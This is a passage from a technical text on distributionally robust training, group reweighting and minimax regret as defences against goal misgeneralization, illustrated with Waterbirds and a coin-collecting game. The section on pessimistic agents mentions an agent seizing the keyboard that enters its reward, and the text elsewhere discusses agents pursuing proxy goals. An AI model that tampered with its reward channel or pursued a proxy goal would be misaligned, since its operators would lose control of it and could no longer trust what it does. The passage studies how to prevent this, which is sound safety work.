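The classic experiment on named groups comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images made by pasting birds cut out of photographs onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, called Waterbirds, 95% of each type appear on the matching background. Its 4,795 images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

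The background is a proxy for the type of bird. A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every image in the two small groups. The test set splits each type of bird equally between backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group. After each example, it multiplies the weight of the example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model in proportion to the group's new weight. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual.

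At first this helped less than the researchers had hoped. Large networks can memorize all 4,795 images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, without learning to recognize waterbirds on land in general. Once the loss is close to zero on every training example, the weighted loss is also close to zero, however the examples are weighted. The researchers therefore prevented a perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping after one pass through the data. The table gives test accuracy on Waterbirds in percent, with the average weighted by the groups' shares of the training data.

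| Regularization | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

Regularization made ordinary training much worse on the smallest groups, because a model that couldn't fit every image fit the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. Under group DRO, the model had to make its errors elsewhere. With the strong penalty, adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

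Fixed weights did nearly as well as group DRO on these images. After tuning, sampling all four groups equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. But on a language task, where words such as "never" were a misleading clue that two sentences contradict each other, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% for ordinary training. Good weights are hard to guess when some groups are harder to learn than others.

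Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so designers must already suspect the background, though approximate knowledge can be enough. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair, and gender was the misleading clue. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

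### Mislabeled and unusual examples

Worst-case weights are largest on examples with high loss, and mislabeled examples have high loss under a good model. If 1% of labels are wrong and weights can be as high as 10, a classifier that gives the correct answer everywhere has a worst-case loss of 0.10, the same as the agent that goes right when 1% of coins have moved.

In *DORO* (2021), Zhai, Dan and colleagues found that DRO did relatively poorly on large real datasets and was very unstable during training. They identified sensitivity to outliers as one direct cause. In *Contextures* (2025), removing suspected outliers from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, greatly changed the performance of two DRO methods. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, as filtering out the worst-fitting training examples at every update. On the original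 COMPAS data, DORO performed better than DRO and was more stable.

A filter that drops the highest-loss examples can also discard the evidence against a proxy goal, because loss alone can't distinguish a wrong label from a rare example that exposes a wrong rule. If 1% of levels have moved coins and the filter drops the 1% with the highest loss, an agent that always goes right has a worst-case loss of 0 on the remaining levels.

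Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, use transport distance instead of the loss to set the weights of training examples, and leave the images unchanged. They build a reference distribution from a small validation set with correct labels and known groups, giving more weight to the rare groups. For each training example, they calculate how extra weight on it would change the transport distance to the reference, comparing only examples with the same label. Examples that bring the data closer to the reference get more weight. A waterbird on land therefore gains weight, while a landbird mislabeled as a waterbird tends to lose it because it looks unlike the reference waterbirds. The method improved on earlier worst-group results, even when the wrong labels were concentrated in the rare groups.

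### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still represent the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson used this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They train a network as usual, then freeze everything except its final layer and retrain that layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. The method reaches a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, slightly above group DRO, and needs group labels only for the small set. The title's claim may be too strong, though. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found that, on realistic medical data, the method could improve accuracy on the worst group but remained susceptible to misleading features.

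Roder and Schweighofer (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to the coin game with no moved coins. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, they trained classifiers on Waterbirds with and without the two small groups. They did not use group labels to decide when to stop training, which may be why group DRO scored lower than in the original study.

| Method | Worst group, all four groups in training | Worst group, small groups removed |
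|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | Above 92% | 92.2% |

When no training image showed a bird against an unusual background, both reweighting methods did worse than ordinary training. Background swapping still worked because it creates new images. A small network, trained on 287 images with the foreground marked, cuts out each bird, and the method pastes it onto another background. The label remains correct because the bird determines it. The researchers had to know that the foreground mattered, but they didn't need examples of the unusual combinations.

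### Finding groups without labels

When the rare examples exist but nobody has labeled them, a first model's mistakes can help find them. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well this works for two classes. Let ρ be the share of training examples where the misleading feature agrees with the label, and let ε be the share where the model's prediction departs from that feature, assumed equal in all groups. Among the model's errors, the share that comes from the rare groups is

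$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%, although the rare groups make up only 5% of the data. For ρ = 0.99 it falls to 33%, and for ρ = 1 it is zero. The method also fails if the rare examples are easy to learn, because the first model then gets them right.

Garg and colleagues send correctly and incorrectly classified examples to separate branches of a network and train each branch further. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, instead cluster the images within each class, use an image generator to make more examples of the rare clusters, and retrain the last layer on a balanced set of generated images. This goes beyond reweighting because it adds new images. The table compares worst-group accuracies from separate studies, so small differences mean little. ExMap, a 2024 method, groups images by which regions influenced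 a first model's prediction. Its figures come from Garg and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None for training | 63–73% | 40–48% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Small balanced set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Garg and colleagues | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
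| Luo and colleagues | None | 89.5% | 85.7% |

The methods without labels now come within a few points of those with labels. On CelebA, Luo and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy from 95.5% to 90.1%. On photographs of cats and dogs with a background absent from training, it raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 79.1%. The training photographs still showed each animal on more than one background, so the method had some variation to use.

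### From a misleading background to a proxy goal

A waterbird on land shows whether a classifier relies on the background, just as a moved coin shows whether an agent has only learned to go right. In both cases, only rare examples like these separate the wrong rule from the right one. The Waterbirds results are therefore good evidence about what reweighting can do when the training data includes such examples, and how it fails when they are missing.

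Results from classifiers are weaker evidence about agents, partly because an agent's actions affect what it sees next, while a classifier's predictions don't change which training images it receives. Reweighting game levels changes how often each level starts, but the agent's behavior determines which situations it meets after that. If it always runs past a coin, it may never experience the reward for stopping, however often the level appears. An adversary that chooses which levels to replay still depends on the agent to explore them.

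High loss is also harder to interpret in a game. Every bird photograph has a correct answer, but a level may be impossible to finish. An agent that earns no reward on a level could be pursuing the wrong goal, lack the skill or have no way to succeed. Weighting by loss alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so an impossible level would receive high weight indefinitely, much like the group with bad cameras.

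The researchers who built Waterbirds also knew which feature was misleading, whereas Langosco and colleagues had to run further tests to infer what their CoinRun agent was following. Grouping levels by coin position would discourage any proxy that fails when the coin moves, but not one that fails only when something else changes.

Finally, accuracy counts each classification error equally, while the harm from a proxy goal can grow with the agent's skill, as it did for the agent that followed a misleading bot through the colored spheres. An 8% worst-group error rate may be tolerable for a bird classifier, but the same rate of goal misgeneralization could do much more harm in a capable agent.

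## What worst-case training gives up

Conservatism is the ordinary performance that worst-case training gives up to protect against bad cases. It can show up as a higher average loss, predictions with too little confidence to be useful, or training effort devoted to noisy cases that no model can predict. In the ten-position game, the agent that gets the coin everywhere gives up nothing, because its loss is zero on every distribution. Worst-case training gives up ordinary performance only when no single policy is best across the ambiguity set.

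### How the price grows with the radius

Suppose the agent can't see the coin. It has to choose one stopping place a between 1 and 10, and its loss is the squared distance from there to the coin. Every training coin is at position 10, so ordinary training gives a = 10. With a transport ball of radius r and a cost of 1 per position, the adversary does best by sending a share r/9 of the coins all the way to position 1. The robust agent then minimizes

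$$\Big(1-\frac{r}{9}\Big)(10-a)^2+\frac{r}{9}\,(a-1)^2.$$

For radii up to 4.5, the solution is a = 10 − r.

| Radius | Robust stopping place | Robust agent's training loss | Robust agent's worst-case loss | Ordinary agent's worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 9.00 |
| 4.5 | 5.5 | 20.25 | 20.25 | 40.50 |

The robust agent's training loss is r², and its worst-case loss is lower than the ordinary agent's by the same amount.

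A small radius raises the average loss only slightly in many other problems too. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025), DRO over a transport ball typically moves the solution from the ordinary one by an amount proportional to the radius. A smooth average loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move raises it only roughly in proportion to the square of the distance.

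In *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) calculated how much variance falls in return for this small sacrifice. Their adversary reweights the data and incurs a penalty of 1/δ per unit of divergence, so a larger δ means more robustness. For small δ and large samples, the average reward on new data falls by about kδ²/2 while its variance falls by about 2kδ, where k depends on the problem. Variance falls faster because, unlike the average reward, it usually has a nonzero slope at the ordinary solution.

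Repeatedly resampling real data gives an estimate of the effect. For a portfolio of ten assets, based on 50 months of returns, a robustness level of δ = 3 cut the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and lowered its average by 0.07%. For a classifier of breast tumors, δ = 0.2 cut the variance by about 33% and improved the average by 1.1%. Such improvements in the average come from limited data and disappear as the sample grows. In the portfolio problem, no level of robustness improved the average.

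In the portfolio problem, the conventional choice of a set that contains the true distribution with 90% to 99% probability corresponded to a δ between 55 and 63, while the researchers considered 2 to 5 reasonable. The resulting portfolios had low variance in later periods, but their average utility was substantially lower than with small δ. The theory that robustness sacrifices little average performance covers only small δ, and protection against a proxy goal may need a large set. A uniformly placed coin is at distance 4.5, where the agent that can't see the coin has the largest performance loss in the table.

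A worst-case guarantee can also become useless when possible situations are far apart. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) shows this for a hub that serves customers at uncertain locations, a problem with the same squared loss. On a row of 100 positions with every training coin at position 100, the lowest possible worst-case loss at radius 1 is 98, compared with 8 on the original row. The robust agent moves only one step in both cases.

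Some of this pessimism is needed for reliability. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) finds that a larger ambiguity set makes predictions of expected loss less likely to be too low but biases them upward, and that DRO strikes an optimal balance between the two. In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024), Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna attribute the conservatism often seen in DRO to assuming nothing about the distribution's form. When they add assumptions about its form in a problem with corrupted data, the ambiguity set is never larger than a confidence set based on a classical optimal estimator. Designers who know something about how deployment differs from training can therefore avoid some of the pessimism.

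### Predictions without confidence

A classifier trained against too large a set of distributions may stop favoring either label. Suppose it gives probability p to one of two labels, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the adversary can make either label correct for the same input, the worst-case loss is the larger of −log p and −log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.5, where the classifier's output provides no information about which label is correct.

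Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, observed a conflict between guaranteed coverage and useful predictions in a logistic regression model trained on 20 labeled breast cancer samples. They increased the radius of a transport ball and recorded the model's highest confidence on any input. Confidence fell to 0.5 at a radius much smaller than the distance to the test data, so a ball large enough to guarantee coverage produced a useless model. The radius that gave the best test predictions was about 1% of that distance, too small to provide the guarantee. On the 14 datasets they tried, using unlabeled data to rule out unrealistic distributions often gave both useful predictions and a meaningful guarantee.

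An imitation learner could become hesitant in the same way. If the adversary can label a screen with a displaced coin either "stop" or "go right", the learner minimizes its worst-case loss by giving each action probability 0.5. An agent that acts on those probabilities no longer follows the proxy goal consistently, but it hasn't learned to get the coin.

### Noisy cases and regret

As Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, point out, a single very noisy distribution can dominate the worst-case loss, as the group with bad cameras did, so that training largely ignores the others. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the lowest loss that any available model could achieve on the same distribution:

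$$\mathrm{Regret}_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}[\ell(\theta,Z)]-\min_{\theta'}\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}[\ell(\theta',Z)].$$

Minimax regret chooses the model whose largest regret over the ambiguity set is smallest.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) compares the two objectives on a small estimation problem. The first distribution always produces 0.1. The second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate for both distributions, and the loss is squared error.

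| Estimate | Loss, constant distribution | Loss, noisy distribution | Regret, constant distribution | Regret, noisy distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

DRO picks 0.6 because its worst loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But any estimate has a loss of at least 0.25 on the noisy distribution. Choosing 0.6 over 0.3 lowers the loss there by only 0.03 and raises it on the constant distribution by 0.21. Minimax regret picks 0.3, whose worst regret is 0.03.

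Regret also has a weakness, because one specialized model can set an unrealistic standard. Agarwal and Zhang illustrate this with three models, shown here with the small constant in their example set to 0.01.

| Model | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

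Model A is perfect on the first distribution and fails on the second, perhaps because it overfits. Because A is perfect on the first distribution, B and C have high regret there. Minimax regret then picks B, which does 0.01 better than C on the first distribution and 0.50 worse on the second. DRO picks C, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

Minimizing regret can also provide less protection than ordinary training. In the hub problem of Kurtz and van Parys, the regret on a distribution is the squared distance from the hub to the customers' average location. Minimax regret therefore places the hub at the center of all the averages the set allows. If customers can be anywhere, ordinary training would choose the same location, so the method adds no protection. In an example with a bounded region, the minimax-regret hub had higher worst-case costs than the ordinary one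 at every radius, including zero. For designers who don't know the right radius, Kurtz and van Parys propose choosing a decision whose worst-case cost stays close to the lowest possible at every radius.

How much DRO loses by ignoring regret depends on the problem. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study linear models with p inputs and m outputs when the training and deployment distributions are within a type-2 transport distance ε. The lowest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee is proportional to κε², where κ grows with the size of the true coefficients and with the noise relative to the least variable direction of the inputs. Minimax regret achieves this rate. DRO achieves it too if the number of outputs is bounded, but otherwise its regret can be larger by a factor of about

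$$\sqrt{\min(p,m)}+\sqrt{m/\kappa}$$

for κ of at least 2. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the first term alone is 10. Ordinary training has no finite bound over the same class of problems, so DRO's excess regret is not a reason to return to average loss. As ε approaches zero for a fixed problem, all three methods are optimal up to constant factors.

### What minimizing regret requires

Agarwal and Zhang also bound the regret of a model trained on n examples. They consider a finite collection of reweightings of the training distribution, with no weight larger than B, and a bounded loss that varies smoothly enough with the prediction. Leaving out factors for the complexity of the models and of the collection, with high probability the trained model satisfies

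$$\max_Q\ \mathrm{Regret}_Q(\hat\theta)\ \le\ \min_\theta\max_Q\ \mathrm{Regret}_Q(\theta)+O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The first term on the right is the best worst-case regret possible with unlimited data. If that is high, more data can't make the guarantee good. For squared loss and a convex class of models, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to B/n when some model has almost no regret on any of the distributions. Under the same conditions, DRO's worst-case loss can still converge at the slower 1/√n rate, because loss varies more from sample to sample than regret does.

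The largest weight, B, measures how rare the important cases are in training. If 1% of training levels have a moved coin and 90% of deployment levels do, B is at least 90. Keeping the formula's error term as small as it would be with B = 1 then takes 8,100 times as much data. A more detailed version of the theorem, which uses the average squared weight, reduces this factor to roughly 90. If no training level has a moved coin, no finite B is large enough.

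Regret is harder to compute than loss because the best achievable loss on each distribution is usually unknown. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm has to solve a full training problem at every step. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by training a separate model for each distribution alongside the main one and using that model's current loss to estimate the best achievable loss. With convex losses, the error in these estimates shrinks fast enough for the method to converge at a nearly optimal rate. But the method still requires an extra model for every distribution, and the convergence proof doesn't cover deep networks.

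### Cautious agents and their mentors

An agent that takes actions can apply the worst case to its beliefs about the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent with many world models, each a hypothesis about which observations and rewards will follow its actions. The agent updates their probabilities as it learns. It then takes the most probable models until together they account for more than a share β of its belief, and chooses the policy

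$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V_\nu^\pi,$$

where 𝓜^β is the selected set of models and V is the expected discounted reward of policy π under model ν. A β closer to 1 makes the agent more pessimistic.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can ask a mentor, such as a person, to choose an action. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's estimated value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

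This could correct a proxy goal in the coin game. After training with every coin at position 10, the agent may have one model that rewards reaching the coin and another that rewards reaching the end of the row. If the next level has its coin at position 5 and only that level's reward counts, stopping at the coin earns nothing under the second model, and going to the end earns nothing under the first. Every plan has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent asks the mentor. The reward for stopping at the coin then rules out the second model. But this works only if the agent considers both models. If it gives the second model 60% probability and β is 0.5, it keeps only that model and goes right without asking.

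Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. They also prove a safety result for any event E that has never happened and that a computation within certain limits can recognize. The agent will never be the first to cause E, with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Here μ_E is a model that matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, and w(μ_E) is its prior probability. No experience before E can refute this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it and sees no value in causing E. The designers don't have to describe E, but they may need to make the agent extremely pessimistic. If μ_E has a prior probability of one in a million, ensuring a failure probability below 1% requires a β above 0.99999999.

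The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit many patterns that people miss, but their argument is informal.

These guarantees require the true world to be among the agent's models, and designers must trust the mentor not to cause the disaster. Computing the agent's beliefs is intractable except for very simple sets of models, and the performance result doesn't limit how long the agent can take to match the mentor. The agent also avoids beneficial events that have never happened, unless the mentor causes them first. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which maximizing the worst possible return did more harm than good. Their own agent is less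 extreme because it ignores the least probable models.

### Whether caution is worth the price

These drawbacks are easiest to justify when a failure would be severe. Suppose robust training lowers the average return by 0.01 per episode and removes a failure that would otherwise occur with probability p. If the failure reduces the return by 1, as missing a coin might, the training is worthwhile only if p is above 1%. If the failure reduces it by 10,000, the threshold falls to one in a million.

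Cohen and Hutter address failures of the second kind. They describe an agent that is unsure whether its reward measures its operators' satisfaction or is whatever number someone enters at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that took both possibilities seriously would value seizing it no more than it would if it were sure its reward measured satisfaction, which is presumably very little. Cohen and Hutter don't consider the matter settled.

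Designers rarely know p. Kuhn and colleagues connect DRO to ambiguity aversion, the preference for known risks over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even though the second may offer better odds. Economists have formalized this preference in a theory where people maximize their worst-case expected utility. The theory shows that worst-case decisions can be coherent, but it doesn't determine how large the ambiguity set should be.

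The main objection is that operators won't use an agent that is too cautious to be useful. Kurtz and van Parys describe conservatism as a hurdle to adoption where extreme caution isn't clearly warranted, since a robust decision may perform poorly if the worst case never happens. Suppose a cautious agent prevents 90% of failures, but operators use it for only a tenth of tasks and an ordinary agent for the rest. If failures are equally common across tasks, the total falls by only 9%. A less robust agent that prevented half of failures and was used for every task would reduce the total by 50%. The objection is weaker where operators bear the full consequences of failures, because they have a reason to accept lower performance in exchange for caution.

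Deferring to a mentor can reduce the loss of usefulness, since the agent can act alone where its models agree. However, the mentor has to be available when the models disagree, and the delay matters in fast tasks. An agent that makes a million decisions a day and asks about one in a thousand would still need 1,000 answers a day.

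## Worst-case regret and worst-case reward compared

Worst-case training may or may not rule out a proxy goal, depending on whether it measures the worst case by regret or by reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training on average reward can accept a policy that pursues the proxy goal, while minimax regret rules such a policy out. They also prove that maximin reward can accept the policy if some levels offer little reward to any policy.

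### Average reward and rare distinguishing levels

In the theory, a game is a finite collection of levels, and a policy's return under the intended goal ranges from 0 to 1. The policy can see which level it is in. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are distinguishing with margin C, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Training produces a policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible, and it could be any such policy.

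To show that this can go wrong, we can build a bad policy level by level. In every level, the policy acts optimally for the proxy goal. In each distinguishing level, we choose proxy-optimal behavior that also falls more than C short of the best return under the intended goal. Such behavior exists by the definition of a distinguishing level. A single policy can combine these behaviors because it observes the level.

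In training, the policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, where behavior that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, the whole range of the return. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. Its shortfalls from the best average return are therefore

$$\text{training shortfall}\le\alpha,\qquad \text{deployment shortfall}>\beta C.$$

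If α is no larger than ε, training may end with this policy.

Suppose 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and the margin is 0.8. The policy's shortfall is then at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, but above 0.8 in deployment.

More distinguishing levels or more precise training would each help. If pursuing the proxy goal lowers reward by about 0.8 in each distinguishing level, and a share α of levels are distinguishing, the policy's average shortfall in training is about 0.8α. Average-reward training rejects the policy once this shortfall exceeds the tolerance ε. This requires α above 2.5% if ε is 0.02, or ε below 0.008 if α is 1%.

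### Why minimax regret excludes the proxy goal

Let G(π; Q) be a policy's regret on a distribution Q of levels, taken here as its average shortfall from the best return in each level. With the same tolerance as before, training for minimax regret, an objective that Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, ends with some policy π such that

$$\max_{Q}G(\pi;Q)\ \le\ \min_{\pi'}\max_{Q}G(\pi';Q)+\varepsilon.$$

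The proof that π does well in deployment has three steps:

1. Because a policy sees the level, one policy can play optimally in all of them. It has zero regret on every distribution, so the minimum on the right is 0.
2. The trained policy therefore has a regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the one in deployment.
3. The policy that plays optimally in every level is also the best policy for the deployment distribution, so regret there equals the shortfall from the best average return.

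In the numerical case, the deployment shortfall is at most 0.02 instead of above 0.8. The bound doesn't contain α, β or C, so it holds however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training data, provided the adversary can choose them.

The bound also holds in each level separately, because the adversary can put all the probability on one level. If pursuing the proxy goal lowers the return by 0.8 in some level, an agent that otherwise plays optimally there can pursue it in at most 2.5% of episodes.

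Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every distribution has a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum. So if another training method protected against every possible shift among these levels, its policy would also pass the minimax regret test.

### Maximin reward and unreachable coins

Maximin reward ranks policies by their lowest expected reward across levels. Let v be the best achievable return in the least rewarding level. No policy can guarantee more than v, because the adversary can always choose that level. Any policy that earns at least v in every level is therefore optimal under maximin, even if it could earn more in some of them.

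Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this to construct a policy that is optimal for maximin reward but does badly in deployment. In levels outside the adversary's worst-case distribution, it earns only the smallest achievable return that is at least v. A low return can also come from lack of skill, so their theorem does not by itself show that the policy pursues a proxy goal. But by the same reasoning, a policy that pursues a proxy goal is also optimal for maximin reward, as long as it earns at least v everywhere.

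Suppose returns are never negative, the best return is 1 in every distinguishing level, and a policy that pursues the proxy goal earns 0.15 there. Add a level where no policy can earn more than 0.1. If the proxy policy earns 0.1 in the new level and at least that much in all the others, it is optimal for maximin reward, yet it still falls 0.85 short of the best return when deployed in a distinguishing level. If every policy earns 0 in some level, the highest possible worst-case return is 0 and every policy is optimal for maximin reward.

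*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a two-level example. A useless policy earns 0 in both levels, while a useful one earns 100 in one level and −1 in the other. Maximin reward selects the useless policy because its worst reward is 0, compared with −1 for the useful one. Minimax regret selects the useful policy because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the useless one.

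Dennis and colleagues also prove a general result for tasks with a clear line between success and failure. They assume that the gap between success and failure rewards is wider than the range of rewards within either, and that some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible. Every minimax regret policy then succeeds in all of those levels too. The assumed policy has a regret smaller than the gap in every level, so a policy that fails in a solvable level, and therefore has a regret of at least the gap there, cannot minimize worst-case regret.

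Unreachable coins have the same effect in the ten-position game. If a wall blocks the coin in some levels, every agent has a loss of 1 in those levels.

| Level | Loss, "get the coin" | Loss, "go right" | Regret, "get the coin" | Regret, "go right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable coin at position 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reachable coin elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
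| Worst level | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two agents have the same worst-case loss, so training to minimize that loss could produce either one. Their worst-case regret differs because a coin that no agent could have reached adds nothing to either agent's regret.

In a transport ball, whether the two agents tie depends on the transport cost of blocking a coin. Suppose moving a coin costs 1 per position, as before, and the radius is 1. If blocking a coin also costs 1, the adversary can block every coin, and both agents have a worst-case loss of 1. If blocking costs 5, the adversary can block only a fifth of the coins. The agent that gets the coin then has a worst-case loss of 0.2, while the one that goes right still has a worst-case loss of 1. The agents tie again if the radius is raised to 5.

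### From every distribution to an ambiguity set

The adversary in these theorems may choose any distribution over the levels, while in DRO it must choose one from an ambiguity set 𝒰, such as a transport ball. The regret bound still holds in DRO because its proof requires only that some policy has zero regret throughout 𝒰 and that the deployment distribution is in 𝒰. Under those conditions, a trained policy whose largest regret over 𝒰 is within ε of the minimum has a deployment shortfall of at most ε.

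The guarantee for each level does not carry over, because a small ball may not include a distribution that puts all its weight on one distant level. At a radius of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.02, the agent that misses every coin from position 5 downward can therefore still meet the minimax regret criterion, as it could when training on worst-case loss.

Ordinary DRO and minimax regret rank agents the same way when the best achievable loss is the same on every distribution in the set, because regret is then the loss minus a constant. In the game without unreachable coins, the best achievable loss is always 0, so worst-case loss equals worst-case regret. The worst-case losses of the agents that see the coin in the original game are therefore also their worst-case regrets.

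If the best achievable loss varies by at most s across the set, ordinary DRO still approximately minimizes the largest regret. A policy's largest regret then equals its worst-case loss minus a constant that is the same for every policy, with an error of at most s. So a policy whose worst-case loss is within ε of the lowest achievable has a largest regret within ε + s of the lowest achievable regret.

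With unreachable coins, s is the largest share of coins that the adversary can block. Suppose the radius is 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.02. If blocking a coin moves a situation a distance of 5, s is 0.02 and DRO guarantees a regret of at most 0.04. This rules out the agent that goes right, whose largest regret is 0.1. If the distance is 1, s is 0.1, the guarantee weakens to 0.12, and that agent passes. Designers can therefore use ordinary DRO if they can define the distance so that impossible situations are far from the training distribution, or leave those situations out of the set.

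Methods for ordinary DRO can also minimize worst-case regret over a ball. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* distinguishes two kinds of regret. Ex-post regret compares a decision with the best one for each outcome, while ex-ante regret compares it with the best single decision for the whole distribution. Minimizing worst-case ex-post regret is formally ordinary DRO with a modified loss. When the policy sees the level, the best single policy plays optimally in each level, so the two kinds of regret are equal. Designers can then replace the loss in each level with the regret in that level and leave the rest of the dual formula unchanged.

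The two kinds of regret differ when the agent must act without knowing the level. The same paper proves that evaluating ex-ante regret over a transport ball is NP-hard for some losses that are the maximum of several linear functions, even though ordinary DRO remains tractable for them. For strictly convex quadratic losses and balls of type 2 or higher, minimizing worst-case ex-ante regret changes nothing, because the solution from ordinary training already minimizes it at every radius.

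### Hidden coins and regret stagnation

The zero-regret policy in the proof exists because the agent sees everything relevant about the level. If it doesn't, two levels may look identical and require different actions. No policy can then be optimal in both, and some regret is irreducible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the deployment shortfall is then at most ε + g, where

$$g=\min_{\pi}\max_{Q}G(\pi;Q)-\min_{\pi}G(\pi;Q_{\text{deploy}}).$$

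Here the policies can use only what the agent observes, and Q_deploy is the deployment distribution. Each policy has a largest regret over all distributions. The gap g is the smallest of these values across policies, minus the regret that no policy can avoid under Q_deploy.

This gap can be large enough to permit a proxy goal again. Suppose the coin game also has levels in which the coin is invisible and may be at any of the ten positions. If the adversary spreads invisible coins evenly across the positions, no policy finds more than a tenth of them, so every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 0.9. Suppose an agent guesses a position at random when it sees no coin. When it does see one, it gets the coin in 10% of episodes and goes right in the other 90%. Its regret is never above 0.9, so it is exactly optimal for minimax regret. Yet if deployment contains only visible coins away from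 position 10, the agent misses 90% of them.

Restricting the ambiguity set can help. If the set allows at most 10% of coins to be invisible, an agent that gets every visible coin and guesses at the rest has regret of at most 0.09. With a tolerance of 0.02, the deployment shortfall is then at most 0.11, compared with 0.92 when the adversary may choose any distribution.

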